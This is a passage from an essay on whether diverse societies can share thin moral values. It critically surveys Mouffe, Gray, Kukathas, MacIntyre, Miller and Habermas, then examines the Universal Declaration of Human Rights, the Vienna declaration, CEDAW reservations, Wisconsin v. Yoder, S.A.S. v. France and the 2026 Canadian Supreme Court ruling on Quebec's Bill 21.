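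### Mouffe on adversaries

Young still hopes that once oppressed groups have a voice, the public can reach decisions according to principles of justice. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe doesn't think any such decision can include everyone. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she criticises Rawls and Habermas for hoping that free and equal citizens could reason their way to agreement. In her view, a political "us" always forms by contrast with a "them". Any settlement also interprets and ranks values in one of several possible ways, and it prevails because its supporters had enough power. She concludes that every consensus excludes somebody and lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. She thinks the winners should admit this, because presenting their settlement as what reason or morality demands implies that the losers are irrational or immoral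 rather than merely defeated.

Mouffe also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people can't communicate just by agreeing on definitions. They must also agree in their judgements, meaning in how they use the words. On this view, rules summarise practices people already share. If she is right, a procedure such as a vote or a hearing works only among people who already judge many cases alike, and even nominal agreement depends on considerable agreement about how to apply the words.

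Mouffe's alternative is agonism, from the Greek word for a contest. She wants democratic politics to turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Politics would do this by offering a choice between, for example, social democrats and neoliberals. When the parties become too similar, she expects people to rally around religion or ethnicity instead, which makes conflicts harder to manage.

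That prediction looks doubtful, at least in this simple form. The two main American parties have moved further apart since the 1980s, and their supporters have come to dislike each other more. Mouffe could reply that they fight largely about identity, which is the kind of conflict she wanted to avoid. But then a vigorous contest between parties isn't enough, and she needs to explain how to keep it from becoming a fight about identity.

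Mouffe accepts some consensus. She says adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but disagree about what the two values mean and how to put them into practice, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". Electra's *agonistic democracy and populism*, an essay from the same school, states that democracy cannot survive without some consensus on its basic values and institutions.

This is a thin consensus. Adversaries agree in name on two general values but disagree about their ranking, many of their applications and probably the reasons for them. The consensus may be slightly thicker than Mouffe's description suggests, because adversaries in her sense must also agree on some important applications. Sharing the word "liberty" with a conservative doesn't make a socialist her adversary unless he also accepts that she may publish, stand for office and govern if she wins.

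The result is fairly close to Rawls's family of liberal conceptions. Both philosophers leave out people who reject liberty and equality. Rawls calls them unreasonable, whereas Mouffe says that democrats make a political decision to exclude them and must take responsibility for it. Mouffe's description is perhaps more candid, but it doesn't change how many people share the values. She rejects the hope of a consensus that leaves nobody out, and still does in *Agonistics* (2013).

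Andrew Knops, a defender of deliberation, objects that if adversaries share principles and can tell where they differ, they are already reasoning together in the way Mouffe thinks cannot settle their disputes. He adds that if they share no principles, nothing will turn them from enemies into adversaries. The first half of his objection seems hasty, since people can share enough principles to argue forever without agreeing. The second half is harder to answer. Mouffe compares changing sides to a conversion and says institutions and ways of life create democrats better than arguments do, but she says little about which institutions would convert somebody who thinks equality is blasphemy.

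### Gray's modus vivendi

The British philosopher John Gray does not think a legitimate state must be committed even to liberty and equality. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he traces liberal toleration back to sixteenth-century Europe and finds two incompatible projects in it. One is to find the best form of government for everyone, and the other is to find terms on which people with different ways of life can live in peace. Gray thinks only the second is worth continuing.

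According to the Hoover Institution's review of the book, his reason is value pluralism, the view that there are many human goods and that some cannot be compared in value. A nun and a mother of six each have something good that the other has given up, and there may be no scale that ranks one life above the other. Gray thinks the same holds for political values, so two societies can settle a conflict between freedom and peace differently without either being mistaken. His example, quoted in The New York Review of Books, is Singapore, where he says people may practise any religion but may not try to convert others. He suggests that this restriction may partly explain why Singapore has had less religious strife than some liberal countries.

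Rawls objected that a modus vivendi fails when power shifts, and Lebanon partly illustrates this. In 1943 its Christian and Muslim leaders agreed to share out the offices of state, and parliament came to have six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones, in line with a 1932 census. The Muslim population then grew faster, Christian leaders resisted a new ratio, and civil war broke out in 1975. Armed Palestinian groups and interference by neighbouring states also helped cause the war. Gray could fairly answer that the bargain had kept a fragile peace for most of three decades, and that many constitutions with loftier principles have done worse.

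A different objection seems to me more damaging to Gray.

A modus vivendi only has to satisfy people who are able to disturb the peace, so a group too small to cause trouble may get nothing from it. Gray's account of Singapore leaves out one such group, the Jehovah's Witnesses. The government deregistered them in 1972, on the grounds that they refuse military service, and has since jailed many of their young men, without threatening the peace between the larger religions.

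Gray says that under modern conditions a government is legitimate only if it upholds the rule of law, has representative institutions, lets citizens remove it without violence, meets basic needs and protects minorities. These requirements would help the Witnesses, but they are a lot to add to a theory of peaceful coexistence. Bacon (2010) argues that Gray has taken the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's case for peace and added parts of the Enlightenment liberalism he claims to reject, including a "universal minimum content of morality". If Gray dropped the additions, liberal states could no longer claim a special standing above other kinds of regime, a drawback described in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*

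### Kukathas and the right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks for less than Gray does. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he imagines society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each island is an association with its own authority and rules. The state keeps the peace between them but doesn't try to make them just, give them a common identity or teach their members to think for themselves.

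Kukathas holds that few things matter more to people than being able to live as their conscience requires. People disagree about justice as much as about God, so a state that enforces one theory of justice will force some of them to act against their conscience. If authority is scattered among many associations, each can still do wrong, but none can impose its mistakes on everybody. Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, bases this arrangement on individuals' freedom to form and leave associations, so groups don't need special cultural rights.

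He accepts that a tolerated community might leave its children illiterate, arrange their marriages or refuse them ordinary medical care. Susan Okin thought such tolerance would harm girls most. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she argued that many cultures aim largely at men's control of women, mostly at home, where outsiders don't see it. When the state defers to a group, it usually defers to the older men who speak for it. In *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), she argued that those with the most reason to leave such groups are the least able to, because girls often get less schooling than boys, marry earlier, and grow up believing that a woman's place is with her family.

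Kukathas replies that people are free to leave if nobody stops them, even if they lose a great deal by leaving. The Hutterites, for example, are a Christian group that holds its property in common. A man who leaves at fifty may own nothing, but by this standard he was free to go. Kukathas also doubts that the state can be trusted to rescue people from their groups, and there is some historical support for this. As Young recounts, American officials in the 1920s sent Indian children to boarding schools, sometimes thousands of miles from home, and forbade them to speak their own languages.

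The danger from the state is real, but the argument that members can leave works badly for children. Unlike the fifty-year-old Hutterite, who has had decades to decide, a twelve-year-old girl never chose her community and can't move out of it. By the time she can, she may have a husband and children. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, agrees with Kukathas that associations may discriminate by race, sex or religion and restrict what their members say. But he insists that leaving must be a real option, which in a modern Western country requires at least that everyone gets an education.

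That amendment changes the theory more than it may seem to. A girl who has learned to read only from scripture may know nothing about renting a room or finding a job, so someone has to decide what schools must teach and then inspect the schools. Some communities will object on grounds of conscience. The right to leave would also be worthless if every island turned strangers away, so Kukathas's theory depends on at least one association taking people in. In practice this is usually the large and fairly liberal society around the islands.

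### MacIntyre on rival traditions

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre doubts that thin values have enough meaning for people to agree on them, and he compared belief in universal human rights to belief in witches and unicorns. *After Virtue* (1981) argues that moral words once belonged to traditions whose members shared an idea of what a human life is for, and that people still use the words but have lost most of that background. In the abortion debate, one side argues from a woman's rights over her body and the other from the wrongness of killing the innocent. Each side reasons correctly from its own premises, but they have no agreed way to weigh those premises against each other, so the debate never ends.

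*Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) argues that standards of reasoning also develop within traditions. MacIntyre counts liberalism as one more tradition, not a neutral judge of the others. Suppose a libertarian and a Benedictine monk agree that workers deserve a fair wage, but the libertarian means any wage the worker freely accepted and the monk means enough to support a family. On MacIntyre's view, they may have agreed on very little beyond the words.

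Walzer defends a milder version of this idea. He thinks that, beyond the thin prohibitions, the just way to distribute a good depends on what the good means to the people who share it. According to Kelly, he argues that medieval Christians had reason to condemn the sale of church offices because they understood an office as calling for piety and knowledge. By the same reasoning, he sees no clear grounds for saying that ancient Athens should have given citizenship to its metics (resident foreigners), since the Greek understanding of citizenship didn't extend to them. Kelly objects that people within a culture disagree about what its goods mean, and that Walzer ends up giving authority to the dominant interpretation. She asks why people with unpopular views should be bound by it. She thinks minimum standards of justice apply to a society even if its members don't share them, which may be right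 but isn't evidence that people agree.

A better reply to MacIntyre is that disagreement requires some common understanding. The libertarian and the monk would both condemn an employer who promised a wage and then paid nothing. Both sides in the abortion debate know why killing an innocent person would be terrible, but they disagree about whether abortion does that. If their concepts had nothing in common, they would be talking about different subjects and wouldn't need to argue.

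MacIntyre himself thinks a person can learn a rival tradition from the inside, much as a child learns a language. Followers of a tradition may also find that it fails by its own standards, and that a rival tradition explains the failure better than their own can. In a late essay, *Intractable Moral Disagreements* (2009), he adds that people who want to find the truth together must speak truthfully, keep their promises and not threaten one another. He derives these rules from the natural law of Thomas Aquinas, but they look much like Hampshire's fair hearing combined with some of Gert's rules. As with Hampshire's norm, someone who doesn't want to inquire with his rivals has little reason to follow these rules.

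### Whether thin values can hold a society together

Even if people understand thin values and agree on them, they may not care about them enough to pay taxes for strangers or accept defeat in an election. The German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde wrote in the 1960s that the free, secular state depends on conditions that it cannot itself guarantee, and he called this the great gamble it had taken for the sake of freedom. He argued that it can survive only if citizens use their freedom with some restraint, out of conviction and a sense of belonging together. If the state tried to produce those convictions by force, it would stop being free.

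The sentence doesn't show that a society needs a common religion or culture, though people often quote it as an argument for one. Citizens might restrain themselves for different reasons, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus. And a state that can't guarantee its preconditions may still be able to encourage them, for example through its schools. In a 2004 discussion with Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, Jürgen Habermas replied that democratic life can itself create solidarity, because citizens come to feel responsible for a constitution whose meaning they keep arguing about. He conceded that the growing reach of markets could erode this solidarity.

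The British political theorist David Miller thinks citizens need a shared national identity as well as common values. In *On Nationality* (1995) he argues that a welfare state asks people to make sacrifices for millions of strangers, and that they do so more willingly for people they see as fellow members of a nation. He describes a nation as having a common history, a homeland and a public culture. He holds that immigrants must be able to help reshape that culture and may keep customs of their own. Northern Ireland gives Miller's view some support. If Catholics and Protestants there overlapped considerably in their values, as Margaret Moore argues, then common values were not enough to make them one people.

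Habermas defends constitutional patriotism, the idea that citizens should be loyal to the principles of their constitution rather than to a national culture. Dolf Sternberger introduced the term in 1979 in West Germany, where national pride had become suspect. Habermas took it up in the 1980s, when he opposed historians who he thought wanted to make the Nazi past seem normal. He argues that the principles are universal but that each people interprets them in light of its own history, and that Germans must do so with the Nazi past in mind. He points to Switzerland as evidence that a political culture can flourish among citizens who speak different languages.

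Critics say that such principles are too abstract to inspire loyalty to any particular state. Norway and Sweden have similar principles, yet Norwegians pay for Norwegian pensions, not Swedish ones. Habermas can answer that Norwegians have their own institutions and their own history of arguing about these principles, but this brings his position closer to Miller's. A constitution may also favour one side in a dispute about identity. Both of Spain's main parties have appealed to constitutional patriotism, but the Spanish constitution of 1978 refers to the "indissoluble unity" of the Spanish nation, which a Catalan separatist can hardly regard as neutral.

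Young, writing against the campaign to make English the only official language of the United States, gives three reasons not to impose unity on a diverse country. It is unrealistic, because some minorities have kept their languages for generations despite considerable pressure. It is unjust, because it makes citizens give up part of who they are. And it tends to deepen conflict, because it makes the dominant group self-righteous and because most conflicts between groups come from domination rather than difference. She could also cite Northern Ireland, where Catholics had long complained of discrimination in housing and jobs. Miller, who opposes forced assimilation, could accept much of this. He disagrees with Young mainly about whether a voluntary national identity can leave enough room for minorities.

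People may also be able to live together with a weaker bond than Miller or Habermas proposes. Gregg (2002), in *Proceduralism Reconceived*, studies Muslim immigrants in France, Germany and Britain, and argues that groups can get along if each can predict how the others will behave, even without sharing their motives. For instance, British family judges could learn about Islamic law and customs without the country setting up a separate legal system, provided that nobody is forced to live by religious rules. Gregg wants accommodation without moral agreement, but he says that people must abide by the outcome of fair procedures even when they lose, and that the procedures will screen out belief systems that reject equality. Accepting these terms requires less than sharing a national identity, though some devout groups would still refuse them.

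### What the critics still need people to accept

All these philosophers' views require people not to settle their differences by force. For Kukathas this is nearly enough, as long as communities also don't use force against members who want to leave. Gray's view also requires the main groups to prefer peace to victory and governments to respect his list of minimum conditions. MacIntyre's also requires truthfulness and kept promises, though only from people who want to reason together.

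Young, Mouffe, Gregg and Habermas also require citizens to regard one another as equals. Young expects groups to justify their demands to people in other positions, Mouffe expects opponents to accept each other's right to compete for power, and Gregg and Habermas expect the losers to respect a fair procedure. Miller also requires a common national identity. Böckenförde requires citizens to have some restraint but leaves its source open.

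The smaller and larger demands differ mainly in whom the agreement protects. Two patriarchal communities could keep the peace for centuries and agree that neither will interfere when the other marries off its daughters. This would satisfy a bare modus vivendi. Young would object that the daughters had no say, and even Kukathas would object if the communities sent runaways back. The more an agreement protects people inside groups, the more likely some groups' leaders are to refuse it.

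Not everyone has to believe in these terms for them to work. A father may let his daughter leave only because he fears the police. But if the police, judges and the voters who support them don't think her freedom is worth protecting, he will soon have nothing to fear. Kukathas therefore needs nearly everyone to obey the terms but fewer people to believe in them, whereas Mouffe and Habermas hope for conviction from citizens in general.

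## Declarations and court cases

Governments and religious leaders have several times signed lists of values meant to suit everyone. Courts then have to apply such lists to people who accept the same wording but want opposite results from it.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In 1947, a United Nations commission under Eleanor Roosevelt was drafting a declaration of human rights. Meanwhile UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, sent thinkers in many countries a questionnaire about what rights people have and why. The reasons they gave had little in common. Mahatma Gandhi replied that he had learned from his mother that all rights come from duties well done. The Chinese philosopher Chung-Shu Lo wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed human rights as such, though they had long accepted that a people may overthrow an oppressive ruler. Others argued from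 Catholic natural law or from Marxism.

Many of the replies appeared in UNESCO's *Human Rights* (1949). In the introduction, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told an often-repeated story. At a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions, somebody was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

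This is agreement on a list of rights without agreement on the reasons for them, much like the unforced consensus that Taylor later hoped for. But Maritain expected the serious quarrels to start when people had to decide how the rights limit one another. That decision depends on which value they put first, so a liberal and a communist could sign identical lists and then build very different societies.

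Maritain's story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. According to UNESCO, Jacques Havet, who coordinated the inquiry, claimed in 1948 that the replies reflected "nearly all the world's national groups". The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who collected the replies in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that most of them came from Western Europe and North America. The inquiry also had little effect on the Declaration, since Roosevelt's commission declined to circulate UNESCO's report. In *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, Pallares Yabur (2018) describes Maritain's part in the drafting as marginal, though he met several of the main drafters and may have influenced them that way.

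An early version of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights stated that human beings are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to add that God had made them in his image. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, pointed out that his country had its own traditions, which he was not asking anyone else to adopt. The delegates left out both God and the words "by nature". Article 1 now declares, without giving a reason, that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.

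The American Anthropological Association thought this could not work. In a statement of 1947, written mainly by Melville Herskovits, its board asked how the declaration could avoid being a list of Western values. Its argument ran roughly:

1. People become who they are through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures.
2. Nobody has found a scientific way of ranking cultures.
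3. Values are relative to the culture they come from.
4. So a declaration built from one culture's values cannot apply to all mankind.

Premise 3 comes close to assuming the anthropologists' conclusion. Premise 1 also has a problem, because respect for individuals is itself a value, one the board seems to have expected every reader to hold. The statement then made an exception for states that oppress their citizens or conquer weaker peoples. The anthropologist Julian Steward objected in 1948 that his colleagues had to choose between tolerating every culture and fighting intolerance. The association later came to support human rights, in a 1999 declaration. Its original worry was still fair, and it was possible to find out whether other peoples would accept the list.

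On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion and to the article on marriage. The Soviet Union and five other communist states complained that the text did too little to guarantee economic rights, failed to condemn fascism and threatened national sovereignty. South Africa, whose government had just won an election on a programme of apartheid, said the list went well beyond generally recognised rights.

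None of these governments publicly opposed human rights. The Saudis disagreed about how one freedom should apply. The communist states disagreed more about how to rank rights, and also about the reasons for them, since they believed the state provides rights. South Africa's abstention is the hardest to reconcile with a thin consensus, because its government disputed whether most of the people it governed were entitled to equal rights.

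The Saudi objection didn't represent Muslims in general. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the freedom to change religion, arguing that the Quran leaves belief to each person's choice. But his vote isn't good evidence of what Pakistanis in general believed, because he was an Ahmadi, a member of a movement that many other Muslims regard as heretical. In 1974 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution to declare that Ahmadis were not Muslims.

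Only four African states belonged to the UN in 1948, one of them South Africa, while Britain, France and Belgium voted as the rulers of large empires. A government could also support the Declaration without planning to change anything, because, as Roosevelt told the Assembly, it was not a treaty and created no legal obligations.

### From Bangkok to Vienna

By 1993 most former colonies had votes in the UN, which held a world conference on human rights in Vienna that year. Asian governments met in Bangkok beforehand to agree on a position. Their Bangkok Declaration accepted that human rights are universal, but added that they must be considered in light of "national and regional particularities" and of different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. It also stressed sovereignty and opposed making aid depend on a country's human rights record.

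In Vienna, 171 states adopted a declaration by consensus. The drafters kept the Bangkok phrase about particularities but swapped the clauses. The Bangkok sentence put universality in the subordinate clause and the particularities in the main one. In the Vienna sentence, the subordinate clause says the particularities "must be borne in mind", and the main clause makes it every state's duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political or cultural system. Both camps could quote the half that supported their position, and it's hard to say how much the governments had agreed on beyond the wording.

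The Vienna text also calls all human rights "indivisible" and asks states to give them the same emphasis. This pleased both governments that cared most about economic development and those that cared most about free elections, because neither group had to accept the other's priorities. But equal emphasis provides no guidance when two rights conflict, which is where Maritain had expected trouble.

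Non-governmental organisations from across Asia had met separately in Bangkok and published a different declaration. They said that universal standards have roots in many cultures, and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate women's rights. These activists had no more claim than the governments to speak for ordinary people, but their disagreement shows that "the Asian view" in 1993 was the view of the governments in office.

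### What governments exempted themselves from

Treaties are better evidence than declarations because they bind the states that join. A state can usually attach a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some part of the treaty, so reservations give a rough record of what states will not agree to even formally. The usual example is the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women. It has 189 parties, nearly every state, though not the United States or Iran.

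Several governments joined with large exceptions. Saudi Arabia said it would not be bound wherever the convention contradicts Islamic law. Israel made a reservation about marriage, which religious courts govern there. India declared that it would apply the articles on custom and marriage only in line with its policy of not interfering in any community's affairs without that community's initiative and consent. India's declaration bears most directly on the problem of identity groups, because it requires the consent of the community rather than the individual. A Muslim or Parsi woman who objects to her community's family law must therefore first persuade the community.

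A large share of these exceptions concern Article 16, on marriage and the family, or Article 2, the general duty to abolish discrimination. Governments objected far less to women voting or learning to read. This roughly fits Okin's view that groups resist equality most strongly in the home.

The number of reservations can overstate or understate disagreement about women's rights. Many reservations apply only to Article 29, which covers how states should settle disputes about the treaty. Afghanistan joined in 2003 without any reservations, yet the Taliban have kept girls out of secondary school since 2021. A government that lists its exceptions may take the rest of the treaty more seriously than one that accepts all of it. Morocco rewrote its family code in 2004 and withdrew its main reservations on marriage in 2011, so at least some of this disagreement was not permanent.

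### The Declaration Toward a Global Ethic

Religious leaders made a similar attempt in September 1993, the same year as Vienna. The Parliament of the World's Religions, a large interfaith meeting in Chicago, published a *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic*, which the Swiss theologian Hans Küng had drafted. Well over a hundred leaders signed it, including Christians, Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs and followers of smaller traditions.

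The text starts from the demand that every human being be treated humanely, and from the Golden Rule, that one should do to others what one would want done to oneself. Four commitments follow:

- to non-violence and respect for life
- to solidarity and a just economic order
- to tolerance and truthfulness
- to equal rights and partnership between men and women

Küng connected these commitments with old prohibitions on killing, stealing, lying and sexual immorality. In 2018 the Parliament added a fifth, to care for the earth.

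The declaration is fuller than the list Walzer expected, and it asks people to accept more demanding beliefs about their own conduct than the UN did. Küng was frank about what he had left out to reach agreement. He did not write in the name of God, because Buddhists could not have signed. He also omitted abortion, euthanasia and other questions on which the religions disagree with each other or are divided internally. The text acknowledges that consensus on many disputed issues in bioethics, sexual ethics and economics would be hard to reach. The signatories also allow an exception to non-violence, accepting that a peaceful order needs defending against violent people.

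This may have been a sensible decision to begin with the easy part, but it limits what the signatures prove. If a drafter removes every sentence that some delegation would reject, everyone will agree with what is left. Here, what is left covers a good deal in general terms, but little of it would decide a case. For instance, the signatories endorsed equal partnership between men and women, though the Catholics among them belonged to a church that ordains only men. The Catholics evidently saw no contradiction. They may have been right if partnership can mean different roles with equal worth, but other signatories surely meant something else by it.

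The signatories had also selected themselves. Many evangelical Christians stayed away from the Parliament, and the local Greek Orthodox diocese withdrew to protest the presence of groups that did not believe in God. People who come to an interfaith meeting are probably more willing than their fellow believers to look for common ground.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The earlier example of agreement in application, in which a fifteen-year-old leaves school to learn the family trade, resembles a real case. In 1968 Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. The Amish are a Christian community who farm, dress plainly and keep apart from modern life. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's.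 A court fined them five dollars each.

When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 1972, Wisconsin argued that children need schooling to take part in democracy and to support themselves as adults. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted both aims but found that the Amish way of life already achieved them. Amish teenagers learned farming and housekeeping from their parents, and hardly any Amish adults lived on welfare or committed crimes. Burger thought one or two more years of school would add little and might destroy the community, and the Court ruled for the fathers.

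Both parties valued education and agreed that it should prepare children for life, but they disagreed about whether learning to run a farm counts as preparation. Wisconsin wanted children prepared for life wherever they might live, while Burger was thinking mostly of life among the Amish.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children whether they wanted to go to high school. The third, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she didn't, so Douglas accepted her father's win, but he wanted the lower courts to hear from the other two. A child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and the case put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents". Burger replied that the state had prosecuted only the parents, and that there was no evidence that the children disagreed with them. That is true, but a fourteen-year-old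 who lives at home is unlikely to leave much evidence of a disagreement if nobody asks about it.

Douglas's objection is harder to resolve than Wisconsin's. Wisconsin and the fathers could in principle have settled their dispute by finding out how Amish children fare as adults. Douglas agreed with Burger that religious freedom matters, but he thought the children had a right to it too. If he was right, the Court had protected a group's right to be different without considering the wishes of the members whose future it was deciding, as Okin and Young both feared.

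Burger also limited the exemption to people with religious reasons. Someone who rejected modern society on philosophical grounds, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have had no claim under the religion clauses. A secular family might therefore raise its children exactly as the Yoders did and still be fined.

### S.A.S. v. France

In 2010 France banned people from covering their faces in public, with a fine of up to 150 euros. A French Muslim woman, whom the European Court of Human Rights called S.A.S., complained that the ban violated her private life and her freedom of religion. She had a university degree and said that no one, including her husband, pressed her to wear the full veil. She wore it when she chose to and was willing to show her face at security checks.

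The French government defended the ban on grounds of public safety and what it called the minimum values of an open and democratic society: equality between men and women, human dignity, and the conditions for living together. The applicant also appealed to equality and dignity, which she believed the law violated by dictating what women could wear.

In 2014 the Court rejected most of the government's case. It held that a general ban went further than safety required, that a state cannot use equality of the sexes to forbid a practice that women themselves defend, and that dignity didn't justify the ban. It accepted only "living together", the idea that people in public places need to be open to contact with each other, and that a covered face is a barrier to that contact. The judges voted fifteen to two that there was no violation. They gave France wide discretion, partly because European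 states had no common approach.

The two dissenters, Angelika Nussberger and Helena Jäderblom, thought the majority had sacrificed concrete rights to an abstract principle. They said nobody has a right to make contact with strangers who don't want it. They also disputed the majority's claim that Europe had no common approach, since nearly all the states under the Court had seen no need for such a ban.

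Some of the disagreement here was about application, especially what equality requires of a woman who chooses the veil. But the deciding question was whether a value that most French people may hold, but that no article of the European Convention mentions, could outweigh freedoms the Convention guarantees. That is a disagreement about how to rank values, and arguably also about whether "living together" is a shared value at all. In practice, it required roughly 1,900 women, by an official estimate from 2009, to live in the way that everybody else found comfortable, although the phrase suggests a very minimal consensus.

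In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee considered complaints from two other women whom France had fined under the same law. It applied an article on religious freedom worded almost the same as the European one, but disagreed with the European Court. It found "living together" too vague to justify a restriction and concluded that France had violated the women's rights.

### Quebec's Bill 21

Quebec's 2019 secularism law, usually called Bill 21, bars public schoolteachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. The law has become stricter since it was passed, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of it on 27 November 2026.

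Quebec's *Act respecting the laicity of the State* (2019) reads in places like a human rights declaration. It bases laicity, or state secularism, on four principles: the separation of state and religions, the state's religious neutrality, the equality of all citizens, and freedom of conscience and religion. The preamble adds that Quebec attaches importance to the equality of women and men. However, the legislators made the law apply despite several sections of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, including those on religious freedom and equality. They could do this because the Charter's "notwithstanding clause", section 33, lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time.

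The law's opponents appealed to the same values. The English Montreal School Board's *Bill 21 in the Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) describes how the lead challenger based its case on the equality of the sexes and the education rights of the English-speaking minority. The board could no longer hire qualified teachers who wear religious symbols, and these teachers are overwhelmingly Muslim women in headscarves.

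Much of the disagreement is about what neutrality applies to. Supporters of the law think that an official who represents the state must look neutral as well as act neutrally. This view has obvious appeal in a province where the Catholic Church controlled schools and hospitals until the 1960s. Opponents think that a teacher is neutral if she treats all her pupils alike, whatever she wears on her head. The 2019 law, Bill 21, was less strict about buildings and did not require any institution to remove a religious ornament. In April 2026, *An Act respecting the reinforcement of laicity in Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2026) extended the ban on symbols to childcare centres and subsidised private schools. It also forbids public employees to treat anyone better or worse because of religion. Most opponents of Bill 21 would presumably support that clause, but not the statement added to Bill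 21's preamble that the framework gives "full effect" to everyone's freedom of religion.

Charles Taylor defended Quebec's language laws but came to oppose restrictions on religious symbols. In 2008 he and the sociologist Gérard Bouchard, as heads of a public commission, recommended banning judges, prosecutors and police officers, but not teachers, from wearing religious symbols. He later withdrew that recommendation, and in 2019 he spoke against Bill 21. He thought no collective goal could override certain liberties, which included religious practice but not the choice of language on a shop sign.

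CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports that seven judges split four ways on eight questions, after hearing from a record 51 outside parties. Six of them held that Quebec had validly used the override, according to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). The law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) counts all seven, because Justice Sheilah Martin also agreed that Quebec had followed the formal steps.

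But a majority also thought the law violates Charter rights. According to Torys, four judges held that courts may declare that a law infringes rights even when an override protects the law. Three of them would have done so here. Martin, the fourth, thought a declaration unnecessary because she would have struck down the ban, so the Court issued none.

The judges disagreed most sharply over whether the override can set aside women's equality. Section 28 guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter", and Martin, Andromache Karakatsanis and Michelle O'Bonsawin concluded that the override cannot set this guarantee aside. They found that the ban falls most heavily on Muslim women. The other four judges treated section 28 as a guide to interpreting other rights, with no force of its own against an override.

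Both groups of judges knew the history of the wording. The politicians who negotiated the Charter in 1981 had made sex equality subject to the override with the words "except section 33", and women's organisations campaigned until the politicians removed them. Emmett Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, thinks this history shows that the dissenters were right. Chief Justice Richard Wagner saw no sign that the campaigners had wanted to rank sex discrimination above other kinds of discrimination. So the change of wording did not settle the ranking, even though people had fought for it for that purpose.

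Paul Wells (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court’s dissenters on the law’s “terrible dilemma”* that all three judges from Quebec upheld the ban, while three of the four women on the panel would have struck it down. Seven judges are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if group membership affects how people apply a value they all endorse.

All seven judges agreed to strike down one part of the law, which required members of Quebec's legislature to work with their faces uncovered. They did so because voters may elect whom they like and the override does not apply to democratic rights. A woman in a full veil may therefore serve in the legislature, although she may not teach in Quebec's public schools.

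The dispute is over how to apply and rank values, and the Court mostly declined to settle either question. According to Wagner, the constitution leaves the decision to override a right with elected legislatures. They must renew an override every five years, next in 2029 for Bill 21. Hampshire recommended this kind of procedural answer, but it has the weakness his critics would expect, since the people the law burdens most are a small minority of voters. Quebec's new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, called the ruling "a victory for secularism", according to Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols* (2026). His party has promised to widen the restrictions, as The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports. The head of the National Council of Canadian Muslims said in Hindustan Times' *Canada’s Supreme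 Court upholds Quebec’s religious-symbols ban* that the law keeps people out of whole professions because of who they are.

### Who signs and who sues

Treaties and judgments are poor samples of what people think, and they err in opposite directions. A government that signs a declaration speaks for its citizens without having asked them, and signing improves its reputation while requiring little of it. This was true in 1948 and is equally true of newer texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Such documents don't show whether the groups within a country agree, because each state has one vote however divided its people are.

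Courts hear only the disputes that people fail to settle themselves. Before the Yoder case, Pennsylvania had the same dispute with its Amish residents and reached a compromise. Amish teenagers there attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, with an Amish teacher, and spent the rest of the time working at home. The Wisconsin Amish proposed the same plan, but the state's school superintendent rejected it. If he had accepted it, there would have been no Yoder case to cite as evidence that Americans cannot agree about how to raise children.

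Both sides in a lawsuit can also be expected to invoke the same values, because a judge can only act on what the constitution or treaty contains. A lawyer whose client cares about obeying God will talk about freedom of religion, and a lawyer for a government that finds veils disturbing will talk about equality. Some of them no doubt mean it, but to find out what people value when they have no case to win, one has to ask them.

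## Comparisons of moral values across cultures

The board of the American Anthropological Association declared in 1947 that values are relative to the culture they come from, but it had no systematic comparison of cultures to support this. Researchers have since made several. Some reviewed ethnographers' accounts of peoples around the world and found mostly agreement. Others asked people in dozens of countries the same questions and found that nations agree on some values and have moved further apart on others.

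### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. In many of these situations, everyone can gain if they first solve a problem. Hunters who would do better together have to agree on where to meet. People who trade favours need protection against neighbours who take and never give. Two herders who want the same pasture could fight over it, but both would be safer if the weaker one backed down, if they split it, or if whoever came first kept it.

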